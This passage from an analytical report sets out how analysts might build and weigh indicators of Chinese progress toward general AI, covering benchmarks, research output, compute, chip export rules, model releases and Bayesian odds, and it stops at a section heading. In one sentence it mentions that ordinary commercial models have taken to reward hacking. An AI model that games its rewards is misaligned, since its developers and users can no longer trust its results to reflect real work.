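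The first row was out of date almost immediately. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning that a model couldn't have memorised. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on it in May 2025. Another chapter of the RAND study records scores on 20 February 2026 of about 85 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which are hard to reconcile with the table's "well below expert level". By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

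The questions in the right-hand column have held up much better than the tests used to answer them. AI performance on unfamiliar problems is still worth monitoring, even though ARC-AGI-2 can no longer measure much further progress. A watchlist should therefore list each question separately from the test currently used to answer it, and date every score.

### Why tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of expert-level questions in 57 subjects released in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. An analyst plotting MMLU scores would have seen the line flatten while the models were still improving.

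High scores can also exaggerate ability. Test questions often leak into training data. In one check that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Companies can also choose which version of a model they submit. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a popular public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version people could download.

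On a watchlist, saturation makes progress look slower than it is, and leaked questions make it look faster. Keeping questions private helps with the leaks, but a test that nobody can inspect is harder for a foreign analyst to run.

ARC Prize's replacement test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to work out what to do over many steps. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' attempts and reasoning, because a score alone doesn't show how a model succeeded or failed.

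By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 100 per cent score alone would suggest that OpenAI was ahead and the test was finished, while the standard results put Anthropic ahead with about a fifth of the test still to go.

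Which result matters depends on the analyst's question. An analyst comparing Chinese and American models should use the standard setup for both, or the comparison will partly measure how much work each company put into the adaptation. An analyst asking whether a capability exists should give more weight to the adapted result, since a laboratory using AI for its own research will set it up as well as it can. A Chinese model's poor score on a standard test therefore doesn't rule out a much better system inside the company.

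Even the standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in about eight months, so an official who received a yearly report on the benchmark could have missed nearly the whole change.

### CSET's study of Chinese research

All these tests require access to a system. When analysts can't access a country's best systems, they can look at what its researchers are working on. CSET did this for China in *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), a follow-up to the 2022 pilot. Hannas, Chang and Chou, joined this time by the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, wanted to know whether Chinese scientists who claimed to be working towards general AI were publishing research that supported the claim.

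They began with abilities that AI lacked and might need, and sorted them into 12 topics, including memory, reasoning, robots that learn from their surroundings, and self-awareness. They wrote search terms in Chinese and English, drawing on the pilot's indicators and keywords, and used them to search the main collections of Chinese and international papers. They excluded pure neuroscience and thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars and face recognition, unless the technology was advanced.

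They also used a points system to find the most promising of the roughly 500 papers from the first search, which covered 2018 to 2022. A paper got two points if their subject expert judged it significant, and one point each for a journal in the top half of the rankings, a national-level funder, more citations than most, and more downloads than most. Papers with at least three points passed, so a paper the expert judged significant needed only one more point.

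About a third passed. The CSET team searched for other work by the same researchers, then added papers by leading scientists they already knew of, from the websites of Chinese AI institutes, and from international conferences. This produced 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. All 12 topics were represented, and another 61 papers discussed general AI without addressing any one topic. The team concluded from this that China's claim to be working towards general AI was genuine, that the talent was spread widely, and that foreign partners helped but didn't drive the work. American institutions appeared on 66 papers, more than those of any other foreign country.

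They also found that the work was concentrated in Beijing, where they credit five institutions with 587 papers, or about 70 per cent of the collection. That figure is almost certainly too high. The 12 most productive institutions in their table have a total of 883 papers, more than the 850 in the whole collection, so papers with authors at several institutions must be counted more than once. Beijing probably still comes first, but by a smaller margin.

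Another finding is partly circular. The pilot had identified 20 organisations as interested in general AI, and 17 of them appeared in the new collection. Those 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for Chinese institutions overall. The CSET team took this as support for the pilot's choices. But they had searched for scientists they knew from earlier CSET work and looked through institutes' websites, so they were more likely to find papers from places they already knew.

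The CSET team acknowledge that they couldn't get the full text of Chinese theses, that secret research wouldn't appear, and that nobody outside the team can reproduce the expert's choices. They also concentrated on ways of imitating human thinking and gave little attention to large language models, which went on to produce most of the progress.

The study's main conclusion is still reasonable if it means only that Chinese scientists were working on these problems. Writing hundreds of serious papers takes more effort than making statements about general AI. But any country with a large AI research community would publish many papers on memory, planning and learning from few examples, whether or not it had a plan to build general AI. The study doesn't compare China with such a country, so its count of 850 papers can't show that China was trying unusually hard. The 61 papers about general AI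 itself are better evidence of intent.

None of the papers shows that China has these abilities. People write papers about machine memory mostly because machines don't remember well. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet a search would have found many papers on the subject. An analyst who counted those papers as progress would have mistaken research on an unsolved problem for evidence that it was being solved.

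To conclude that a laboratory has a capability and is not just working on it, an analyst needs evidence of a working system, such as a released model that outsiders can test on new problems or a result that another laboratory has reproduced. The analyst can also use the canary map to check for later work that depends on the capability. If a Chinese laboratory had solved flexible memory, other Chinese researchers should soon be using its method in agents that keep learning from changing data, and writing about the agents instead of the memory.

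## Fitting general signs of technological effort to one country

A country that wants a new fighter jet, a better battery or a general AI will spend money, hire people, put up buildings and buy equipment. Many of the pilot's indicators come from this common pattern. Hannas and colleagues published a general list of 31 entries, many of which would suit almost any technology. The entries have no amounts, dates or sources, so an analyst has to add those before anyone can tell whether an entry has occurred.

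An analyst can follow many of these signs from outside, without testing a model, but they mostly show how hard a country is trying.

### Turning a general sign into a Chinese indicator

For each general sign, an analyst asks who would record the activity and what else could explain it, as with the steps of a scenario. The analyst also chooses a local institution, establishes its normal level of activity, and decides how large or unusual a change must be to matter. The table lists the institutions, records and important changes for six entries on the pilot's list. It uses the earlier example target of an AI system in China that, by the end of 2028, can complete month-long AI research projects.

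| General sign | Institutions in China | Where to look | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger budgets | State venture funds, city governments, company owners | Fund records, company accounts, city budgets | A laboratory spends far more than it earns on research with no product in view |
| Specialists from abroad | AI companies, state-backed institutes | Staff pages, job histories, addresses on papers | Several people who have built AI research agents join one team within months |
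| Researchers who stop publishing | Company laboratories, leading universities | Databases of papers and shared code | Most of a team goes quiet on one topic but keeps hiring |
| Concentrations of compute | Huawei, AI developers, provincial computing centres | Satellite images, power supplies, company statements | One developer reserves a very large cluster for its own research |
| Procurement | Ministries, state laboratories, AI companies | Tender notices, customs records | Buyers ask for software that designs and runs experiments unattended |
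| Research at defence universities | Seven universities with close ties to the arms industry | Papers, patents, joint laboratories | A leading developer shares staff and compute with one of them, and their joint papers stop |

The normal levels and the innocent explanations take longer to set out, and they decide how much each sign is worth.

### Money

Much of the Chinese state's money reaches AI companies through guidance funds, which invest pooled public and private capital in line with official goals. *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, cites research estimating that government venture funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The money went to 9,623 firms, an average of about $19 million each, including companies working on robotics, big data and face recognition. A report that a province had put another $500 million into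 AI would therefore not be unusual.

Announcements are also weaker evidence than records of actual investment. ITIF notes that guidance funds in general have tended to raise less than planned and often failed to invest what they raised.

Comparing what a laboratory spends with what it earns is more revealing. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of those firms started a training run costing billions of dollars, its customers could not be paying for it, and an analyst should find out who was. There may still be an innocent explanation. DeepSeek, for example, belongs to a hedge fund that could pay for research without asking for a quick return.

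### Specialists who arrive and researchers who go quiet

In 2022 it made sense to watch for scientists returning from abroad. Zhu Songchun, for example, came back from the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. But ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) gives much of the credit for DeepSeek to engineers who trained in China. Analysts who counted returnees would have missed the most important Chinese laboratory of that year. The watchlist entry works better if it tracks people's skills, wherever they learned them.

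The pilot's list also includes the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, and the evidence was good because a whole field had gone silent at once. A single Chinese researcher who stops publishing, however, has probably taken a management job, joined a company that doesn't care about papers, or changed subject. An analyst needs several years of each team's output to recognize a normal gap in publishing.

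Since 2025 the Chinese government has made this sign harder to read. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their foreign travel plans, and in 2025 the authorities told leading founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026, important staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that some of their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips.

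An analyst who used conference attendance to spot missing researchers would now get many false alarms, because a scientist who is absent from a conference in Vancouver may not have permission to travel. Papers and shared code are safer evidence. China's travel curbs may also reduce the number of specialists who come home, since some engineers will choose careers abroad. A fall in returnees after 2026 would therefore not show that China was trying less hard.

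The travel curbs are themselves evidence, though it isn't clear how strong. Beijing has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, and extending this to private AI companies suggests that officials now consider the work strategic. But officials were also angry that Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and they may mainly want to stop more companies from leaving. The Straits Times reports that they choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, so the names on the list would help an analyst judge the motive. A list of well-known founders would suggest a fear of losing companies, while a list full of little-known engineers who automate research would be much stronger evidence of an effort to build general AI.

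### Data centres and chips

New data centres are common in China. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 633 large and very large ones in 2023, as well as 14 national supercomputing centres. To judge whether a new one is significant, an analyst has to find out how much AI computing it can do and who uses it.

Outsiders can often estimate how much computing power a site has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and chip data to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. The site is large by Chinese standards, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 and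 its computing capacity to grow by about three-quarters, so an analyst who tracked only the power supply would overestimate the growth in computing.

National totals depend heavily on what the estimator counts:

| What the estimate counts | China's share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland customers, to the end of 2025 | Just over 5 per cent |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10 per cent |
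| Compute that Chinese users can reach, including rented compute abroad | About 14 per cent |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and the middle row from the same group's import data. The bottom row is based on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of 20 million. An analyst who used the ownership figure one year and the access figure the next would report that China's share had nearly tripled, even if nothing had changed. The choice of figure should depend on the target. For a Chinese organisation trying to automate research, the access figure is the relevant one because it counts the compute available for use.

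Figures on Chinese-made chips can mislead in a similar way. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90 per cent of domestic sales in 2026, up from 45 per cent in 2025. Their share is rising largely because Nvidia has almost stopped selling in China, so it is a poor measure of growth in Chinese capacity. TrendForce expects Chinese companies' shipments to rise by a little over 83 per cent. If both figures refer to numbers of chips, the whole Chinese market would shrink by about 8 per cent.

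For now, Huawei's output depends less on its chip designs than on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory. The pilot's entry for "hardware advances" would therefore be more useful if it tracked Chinese production of this memory. Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip from late 2027 to the first quarter, but how much the chip helps will depend on how much memory the company can get for it.

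The same number of chips can also do very different work. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to operate its models. Training is harder on Huawei hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange data quickly, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the bandwidth of Huawei's chip network at less than half that of Nvidia's. DeepSeek probably wants the site to serve more customers, but the chips could also run AI agents that do research, so an analyst would want to know whether customers or DeepSeek's own researchers were using it.

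Slow or rationed service while a developer's chip supply grows might help answer that question, but it is a weaker sign in China, where shortages are normal. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and soon apologised for how slowly it ran.

### Purchases and defence universities

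Hannas and colleagues' examples of procurement "red flags" include purchases of AI and face-recognition software by the police and state-security ministries. Such purchases matter for people living under surveillance, but they are poor evidence of general AI, because face recognition is a narrow technology that many governments buy. For the worked target, an analyst would look for tenders that describe agents running experiments, or tools for supervising many such agents.

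Orders for Chinese chips are also ambiguous. Beijing's city government subsidises companies that buy them, and national policy also encourages these purchases, so a laboratory that orders Huawei hardware may be following instructions or taking a discount. An order that went against policy would be better evidence of the laboratory's priorities. If a company with easy access to Huawei chips took legal risks to obtain Nvidia ones, it was probably planning a demanding training run.

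Customs records sometimes show evidence of such risk-taking. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling but doesn't prove it, since two countries' trade figures often disagree when goods pass through a third. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, which an analyst who relied on legal sales would have missed. Smuggling on this scale shows strong demand for chips but doesn't show what the buyers wanted them for.

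The entry for defence universities refers to the "seven sons of national defence", a group of engineering universities that grew out of China's arms industry and still supply it with research and graduates. They also do a lot of ordinary AI research. One of them, the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, ranked third in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015, with 748. By 2020 it had fallen to thirteenth, with 701, while the rest of the country published more. A search for AI papers from these universities would normally return hundreds of results every year.

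Hannas and colleagues cite academics at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences who called in 2018 for more research on using general AI in weapons. But a joint paper by a defence university and an AI company is more likely to concern drones or radar than general AI. This sign helps an analyst work out who would use a general AI, but it should count for little in judging whether one is coming.

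### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies found they could use American chips without importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after Washington restricted exports to China, and data centres in the region rented computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. But the bureau now maintains that supplying chips for such rentals to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

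A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end the practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips covered by the rule needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of peak chip speed, and the limit equals about 750 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the capacity at Horinger. The limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones and includes access through intermediaries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers compute used to train models for Chinese companies. Data centres that already had such customers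 must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep them.

The rule disrupts several baselines. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 Chinese companies rent far more computing power at home. An analyst watching only China would see a sudden expansion, although the companies might just be replacing what they had lost in Malaysia. Announcements of foreign rentals will probably also become rarer, and some companies that stop announcing them may still have the compute.

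The rule should also create new evidence, most of it held by governments. Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them, and a data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign. American officials will see the licence applications, but analysts who rely on open sources will see much less. However, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

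### Release dates

Moonshot released three major models at six-month intervals, Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, which gives analysts an unusually clear baseline. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes Moonshot as particularly exposed to the new rule because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. The company expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, and one source thought its next flagship, K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it is looking for compute in Europe.

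A late K4 would not necessarily mean that the rule had worked. American companies have also become better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay that had built up by then. And if Moonshot had finished K4 but was keeping it for its own research, outsiders would see the same delay.

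Comparing companies would help identify the cause of a slowdown. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on foreign data centres, while DeepSeek and Zhipu have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fell behind in 2027 and DeepSeek did not, the US curbs would be the most likely cause. If all of them fell behind together, the loss of distillation or a shared technical problem would better explain it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects the loss of distillation to slow smaller updates soon and the loss of compute to slow the large training runs behind flagship models, so the type of release that is delayed would also help identify the cause.

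An analyst should also define a major release in advance. Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro on the market by late November, and a lenient analyst could count it as one and report that the company was still on schedule.

### Results from testing Chinese models

Tests of released models show whether a country's effort has produced results. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that they trailed the best American models, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity. The agency ran the same tests on the Chinese and American models, but it belongs to one of the competing governments.

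By late November 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index of many benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Tom's Hardware article that reports these scores, notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores slightly. Comparing the new scores with old ones would therefore make Chinese progress look slower than it was. The article's headline figure, a nine-month gap, is an estimate of what may happen if distillation gets harder. The measured gaps it mentions are shorter, at three to six months for open models in September and six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

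Many Chinese models were trained using American chips or American models' answers, so their scores don't show what China could do if it lost both. Chan therefore prefers to measure the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. A good watchlist entry based on this would be a model trained only on Chinese hardware that comes within six months of the best American model on long research tasks. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can keep long training runs going at all.

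### Why more effort need not mean more progress

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements have made compute about 2.5 times as effective each year. Multiplying a country's compute by this gain gives its *effective compute*. If a country lost half its chips in a year but kept up with the new algorithms, an analyst who counted only chips would report a decline even though the country's effective compute had risen by 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25).

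They would still be falling behind. According to Korinek, the compute behind the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, which multiplied effective compute by 10. The leaders' advantage would therefore be eight times as large at the end of that year as at the start. Chip counts are better evidence of whether China can keep up with the United States than of whether it is moving towards general AI, which is the question the worked target depends on.

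The estimate of 2.5 is an average from a particular period, and not every laboratory can use every new method. But Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have reason to look for ways to use less computing power. Zhipu says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times the size. If that is roughly true, an indicator based on model size would have understated the model's performance.

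Money and equipment can also produce very little. China has planned a national network to link data centres in different regions, but mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and institutional inefficiency have held it back, according to Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025). A count of finished data centres would include ones that do little useful work.

Analysts can guard against both mistakes by pairing every sign of effort with a sign of results. Korinek suggests following research breakthroughs, new products, financial markets and the use of AI across the economy, and treats breakthroughs that automate research as especially important. For the target of month-long research projects, those breakthroughs and the abilities of new products are suitable results to pair with chip counts. Share prices are much weaker evidence because they reflect investors'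 expectations, which may be wrong.

### What is Beijing trying to do?

Statements of intent are the easiest general sign to find in China, but experts disagree about what they mean. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Communist Party has gradually moved towards making AGI an explicit goal. The national AI plan of 2017 already listed theories of general AI as a research topic. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into unexplored territory in AI. Beijing's city government backed Zhu's institute in 2020 and published measures in 2023 that called for new paths to general AI. Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

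Johnson argues that Beijing can pursue AGI and put today's AI to work at the same time. In his account, wide use brings money and political support, and frontier research frees China from relying on foreign technology.

Others think China's main aim is to spread AI through its economy. Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises foreign companies in China, wrote in July 2025 that China had not officially made AGI a national goal and that its real strength was deploying AI on a large scale. The first claim has become harder to defend since the five-year plan of March 2026 called for exploring pathways to general AI, which is a national commitment of a sort. But the AI+ plan's targets support the sceptics, because a country could meet them with models that fall far short of AGI. They require new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

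Johnson's evidence varies in strength. The city programmes are good evidence because they name general AI and describe research towards it. His evidence is weaker when he infers an interest in AGI from texts that don't mention it. He concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, but argues that the speech presupposed the ambition. He also counts a ministry meeting in June 2025 about using "general large models" in factories as evidence, although that phrase normally refers to ordinary general-purpose models. Local programmes can also have local motives. Anhui province held a general AI competition in 2023 and offered subsidies to winners who brought their projects to Anhui, which looks like an attempt to attract business.

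A more basic difficulty is that if research and wide use reinforce each other, almost anything China spends on AI fits Johnson's argument. To test the argument, an analyst has to find cases where the two compete for scarce resources.

| Observation | If AGI is central | If wide use is the main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets Chinese chips when foreign rentals become scarce | A few developers get large clusters for long training runs | Many firms get small amounts, and factories and public services come first |
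| What officials have to achieve | Targets for what models can do, or for automating research | Targets for adoption and productivity |
| What happens to laboratories without products | The state supports them through years of losses | Support depends on finding customers |
| What happens when a developer has a much stronger model | Officials let it keep the model for research | Officials press it to supply industry quickly |

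The top row may soon provide an answer. If Moonshot loses its foreign compute in February 2027, Beijing will have to decide whether to find it a large block of Huawei chips for K4. By 2024, at least 16 local governments were already giving companies vouchers for subsidised computing, a policy that spreads chips widely. If these voucher schemes kept expanding while Moonshot waited for the chips, Johnson's argument would look weaker. Subsidies for Chinese chips and restrictions on researchers' travel would not help settle the question, because Beijing would want both under either strategy.

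On present evidence, the Chinese government wants general AI as one goal among several, and its firmest commitments are to AI adoption. Those priorities matter less for the worked target, because success by any organisation in China would count. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A company with that ambition and enough chips could build an AI researcher while the government was still focused on adoption.

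### Refitting the indicators to a smaller country

A watchlist written for China will mislead an analyst who only changes the country's name. Malaysia, for example, has many advanced chips, but foreign companies rent much of the computing and foreign partners supply much of the technology. An analyst therefore has to establish who controls the work and whether it would continue if the partners left.

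| General sign | Where to look | Normal level and innocent explanation | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations of compute | The planned disclosures of chip imports and power use | Already a leading importer of AI chips, largely to serve foreign tenants | A Malaysian organisation reserves a large cluster to train its own model |
| Procurement | US licence records, customs data | Foreign cloud companies buy chips for their own data centres, and some buyers may resell to China | A Malaysian laboratory applies for the chips itself and can show that it will use them |
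| Specialists from abroad | Work permits, staff pages, partners' announcements | Foreign engineers come to install and run equipment, then leave | Foreign researchers stay on and train models with a local team |

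## Choosing and weighing indicators

An analyst can easily draw more than a hundred candidate signs from the scenarios, the lists of missing abilities and the usual marks of a growing programme. Nobody can check that many properly, and most of them would reveal very little. A sign is worth watching only if seeing it or not seeing it would change the analyst's estimate, so the analyst has to consider each sign's weight while choosing the list.

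To judge whether any Chinese organisation will meet the example target of month-long AI research projects, the analyst must answer smaller questions about particular organisations. Suppose one question is whether a certain state-backed laboratory is running an undisclosed, concentrated general AI effort.

Indicators are better suited to detecting a hidden programme at one laboratory than to predicting when general AI will arrive. The CIA's training aid *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), based on a review of more than two dozen intelligence surprises between 1939 and 2010, separates deliberate acts by a single actor from slow transformations such as industrial revolutions. For deliberate acts, it recommends checking warning indicators regularly. In a transformation, people usually know what is driving the change but misjudge its scale. A hidden programme is a deliberate act, even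 if it might start a transformation.

### Four tests for a candidate

Analysts commonly test each candidate indicator for four properties. An indicator is *observable* if it would leave a trace in a source the analyst can access. It is *reliable* if different people checking the same sources would agree on whether it had happened. It is *stable* if its meaning stays the same from year to year, so the analyst can compare one year with another. It is *distinctive*, or diagnostic, if it would be much more common under the hypothesis than under any rival explanation.

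Here is how six candidates might do for the state-backed laboratory.

| Candidate sign | Weakest point | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Its director says it wants to build general AI | Distinctive: many laboratories say so | Drop |
| AI agents run most of its experiments | Observable: only the staff would know | Record as a blind spot |
| Its researchers show "growing interest" in general AI | Reliable: two analysts would draw the line in different places | Rewrite as a count of papers, or drop |
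| Its model scores above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Stable: the best commercial models now do this | Drop |
| A productive team stops publishing | Observable: it takes months to notice | Keep |
| It buys far more compute than its products need | Reliable: somebody has to define "need" | Keep, with a definition |

Analysts can often fix a vague candidate indicator by making it more specific. For example, they could replace "stops publishing" with "a team that averaged six papers a year for three years publishes none for nine months, while its staff page lists at least as many people". Two analysts could check that separately and get the same answer.

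Stability is the easiest test to forget, because an indicator that passes it when the analyst writes the list can fail a year later. The CIA aid therefore advises analysts to reassess their indicators regularly as well as monitor them. Reward hacking, for example, lost its value as an indicator once ordinary commercial models started doing it.

The list gets shorter again when the analyst merges signs that would always appear together. If the laboratory opens a new site, it will get a building permit, sign a power contract and post a batch of job ads. These are three sources for one indicator, and an analyst who lists them separately will feel much more certain than the evidence justifies.

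A short list will miss things nobody thought of. The CIA aid recommends looking closely at anomalies, because the first clues to a sudden change tend to be isolated and irregular. An analyst could keep a separate log of anomalies that match no indicator and read through it at each review of the list.

### Signs for and against

If a list contains only signs that favour the hypothesis, every sign analysts find raises their estimate of its probability. They guard against this by listing rival hypotheses and asking how likely each sign would be under each one. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, turned this practice into a method called analysis of competing hypotheses.

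| Sign | Hidden general AI effort | Ordinary commercial growth | Chasing state grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director says the laboratory wants general AI | Very likely | Likely | Very likely |
| A productive team stops publishing | Quite likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely, since papers help to win grants |
| A large compute purchase that no product explains | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
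| The laboratory rents most of its chips to customers | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| It shows its best results at trade fairs | Unlikely | Likely | Very likely |

The director's statement is nearly useless because it would be likely in every column. The bottom two rows are evidence against a hidden effort, and an analyst should look for them as hard as for the others. If the laboratory is renting most of its chips to customers, the purchase has an ordinary explanation.

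The method can't assess a rival explanation that nobody wrote down. For instance, classified work on military drones would explain both the silent team and the extra chips, but the table has no column for it.

### Turning signs into odds

To combine signs of different strength, analysts can use odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Each sign has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the sign is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

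posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of sign 1 × likelihood ratio of sign 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst looks at the signs. Multiplying the ratios together is correct only if the signs are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

In this invented example, the analyst starts by giving the hidden effort a 10 per cent chance and then finds three signs.

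| Sign | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after this sign alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of intent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| A team stops publishing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |
| Unexplained large compute purchase | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 25% |

If the hypothesis is true, the statement is the most likely of the three signs, but it barely changes the estimate because it is almost as likely if the hypothesis is false. The team's silence is the least likely of the three and changes the estimate most.

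If all three signs are independent, the new odds are 1/9 × 1.125 × 4 × 3 = 1.5, or a probability of 60 per cent. Without the statement, the probability would be 57 per cent.

If 100 of 1,000 such laboratories have a hidden programme, about 22 of those 100 would show all three signs (100 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6). About 14 of the 900 without a programme would also show them (900 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2). An analyst who finds all three signs is therefore looking at one of about 36 laboratories, 22 of which have a hidden programme. Laboratories without a programme rarely show all three signs, but they are nine times as common, so they still make up 40 per cent of this group.

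The "if false" figures are hard to estimate because each has to cover every rival explanation at once. Suppose that a laboratory with no hidden programme is either growing commercially (70 per cent likely) or chasing grants (30 per cent). If a commercial team has a 13 per cent chance of going quiet and a grant-seeking team has a 3 per cent chance, the combined figure is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.10. Now suppose the analyst adds drone work as a third explanation, giving it a tenth of the innocent cases and a 90 per cent chance that the team goes quiet. The combined figure rises to 0.18, and the likelihood ratio of the silent team falls from 4 to 2.2.

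### Signs that share a cause

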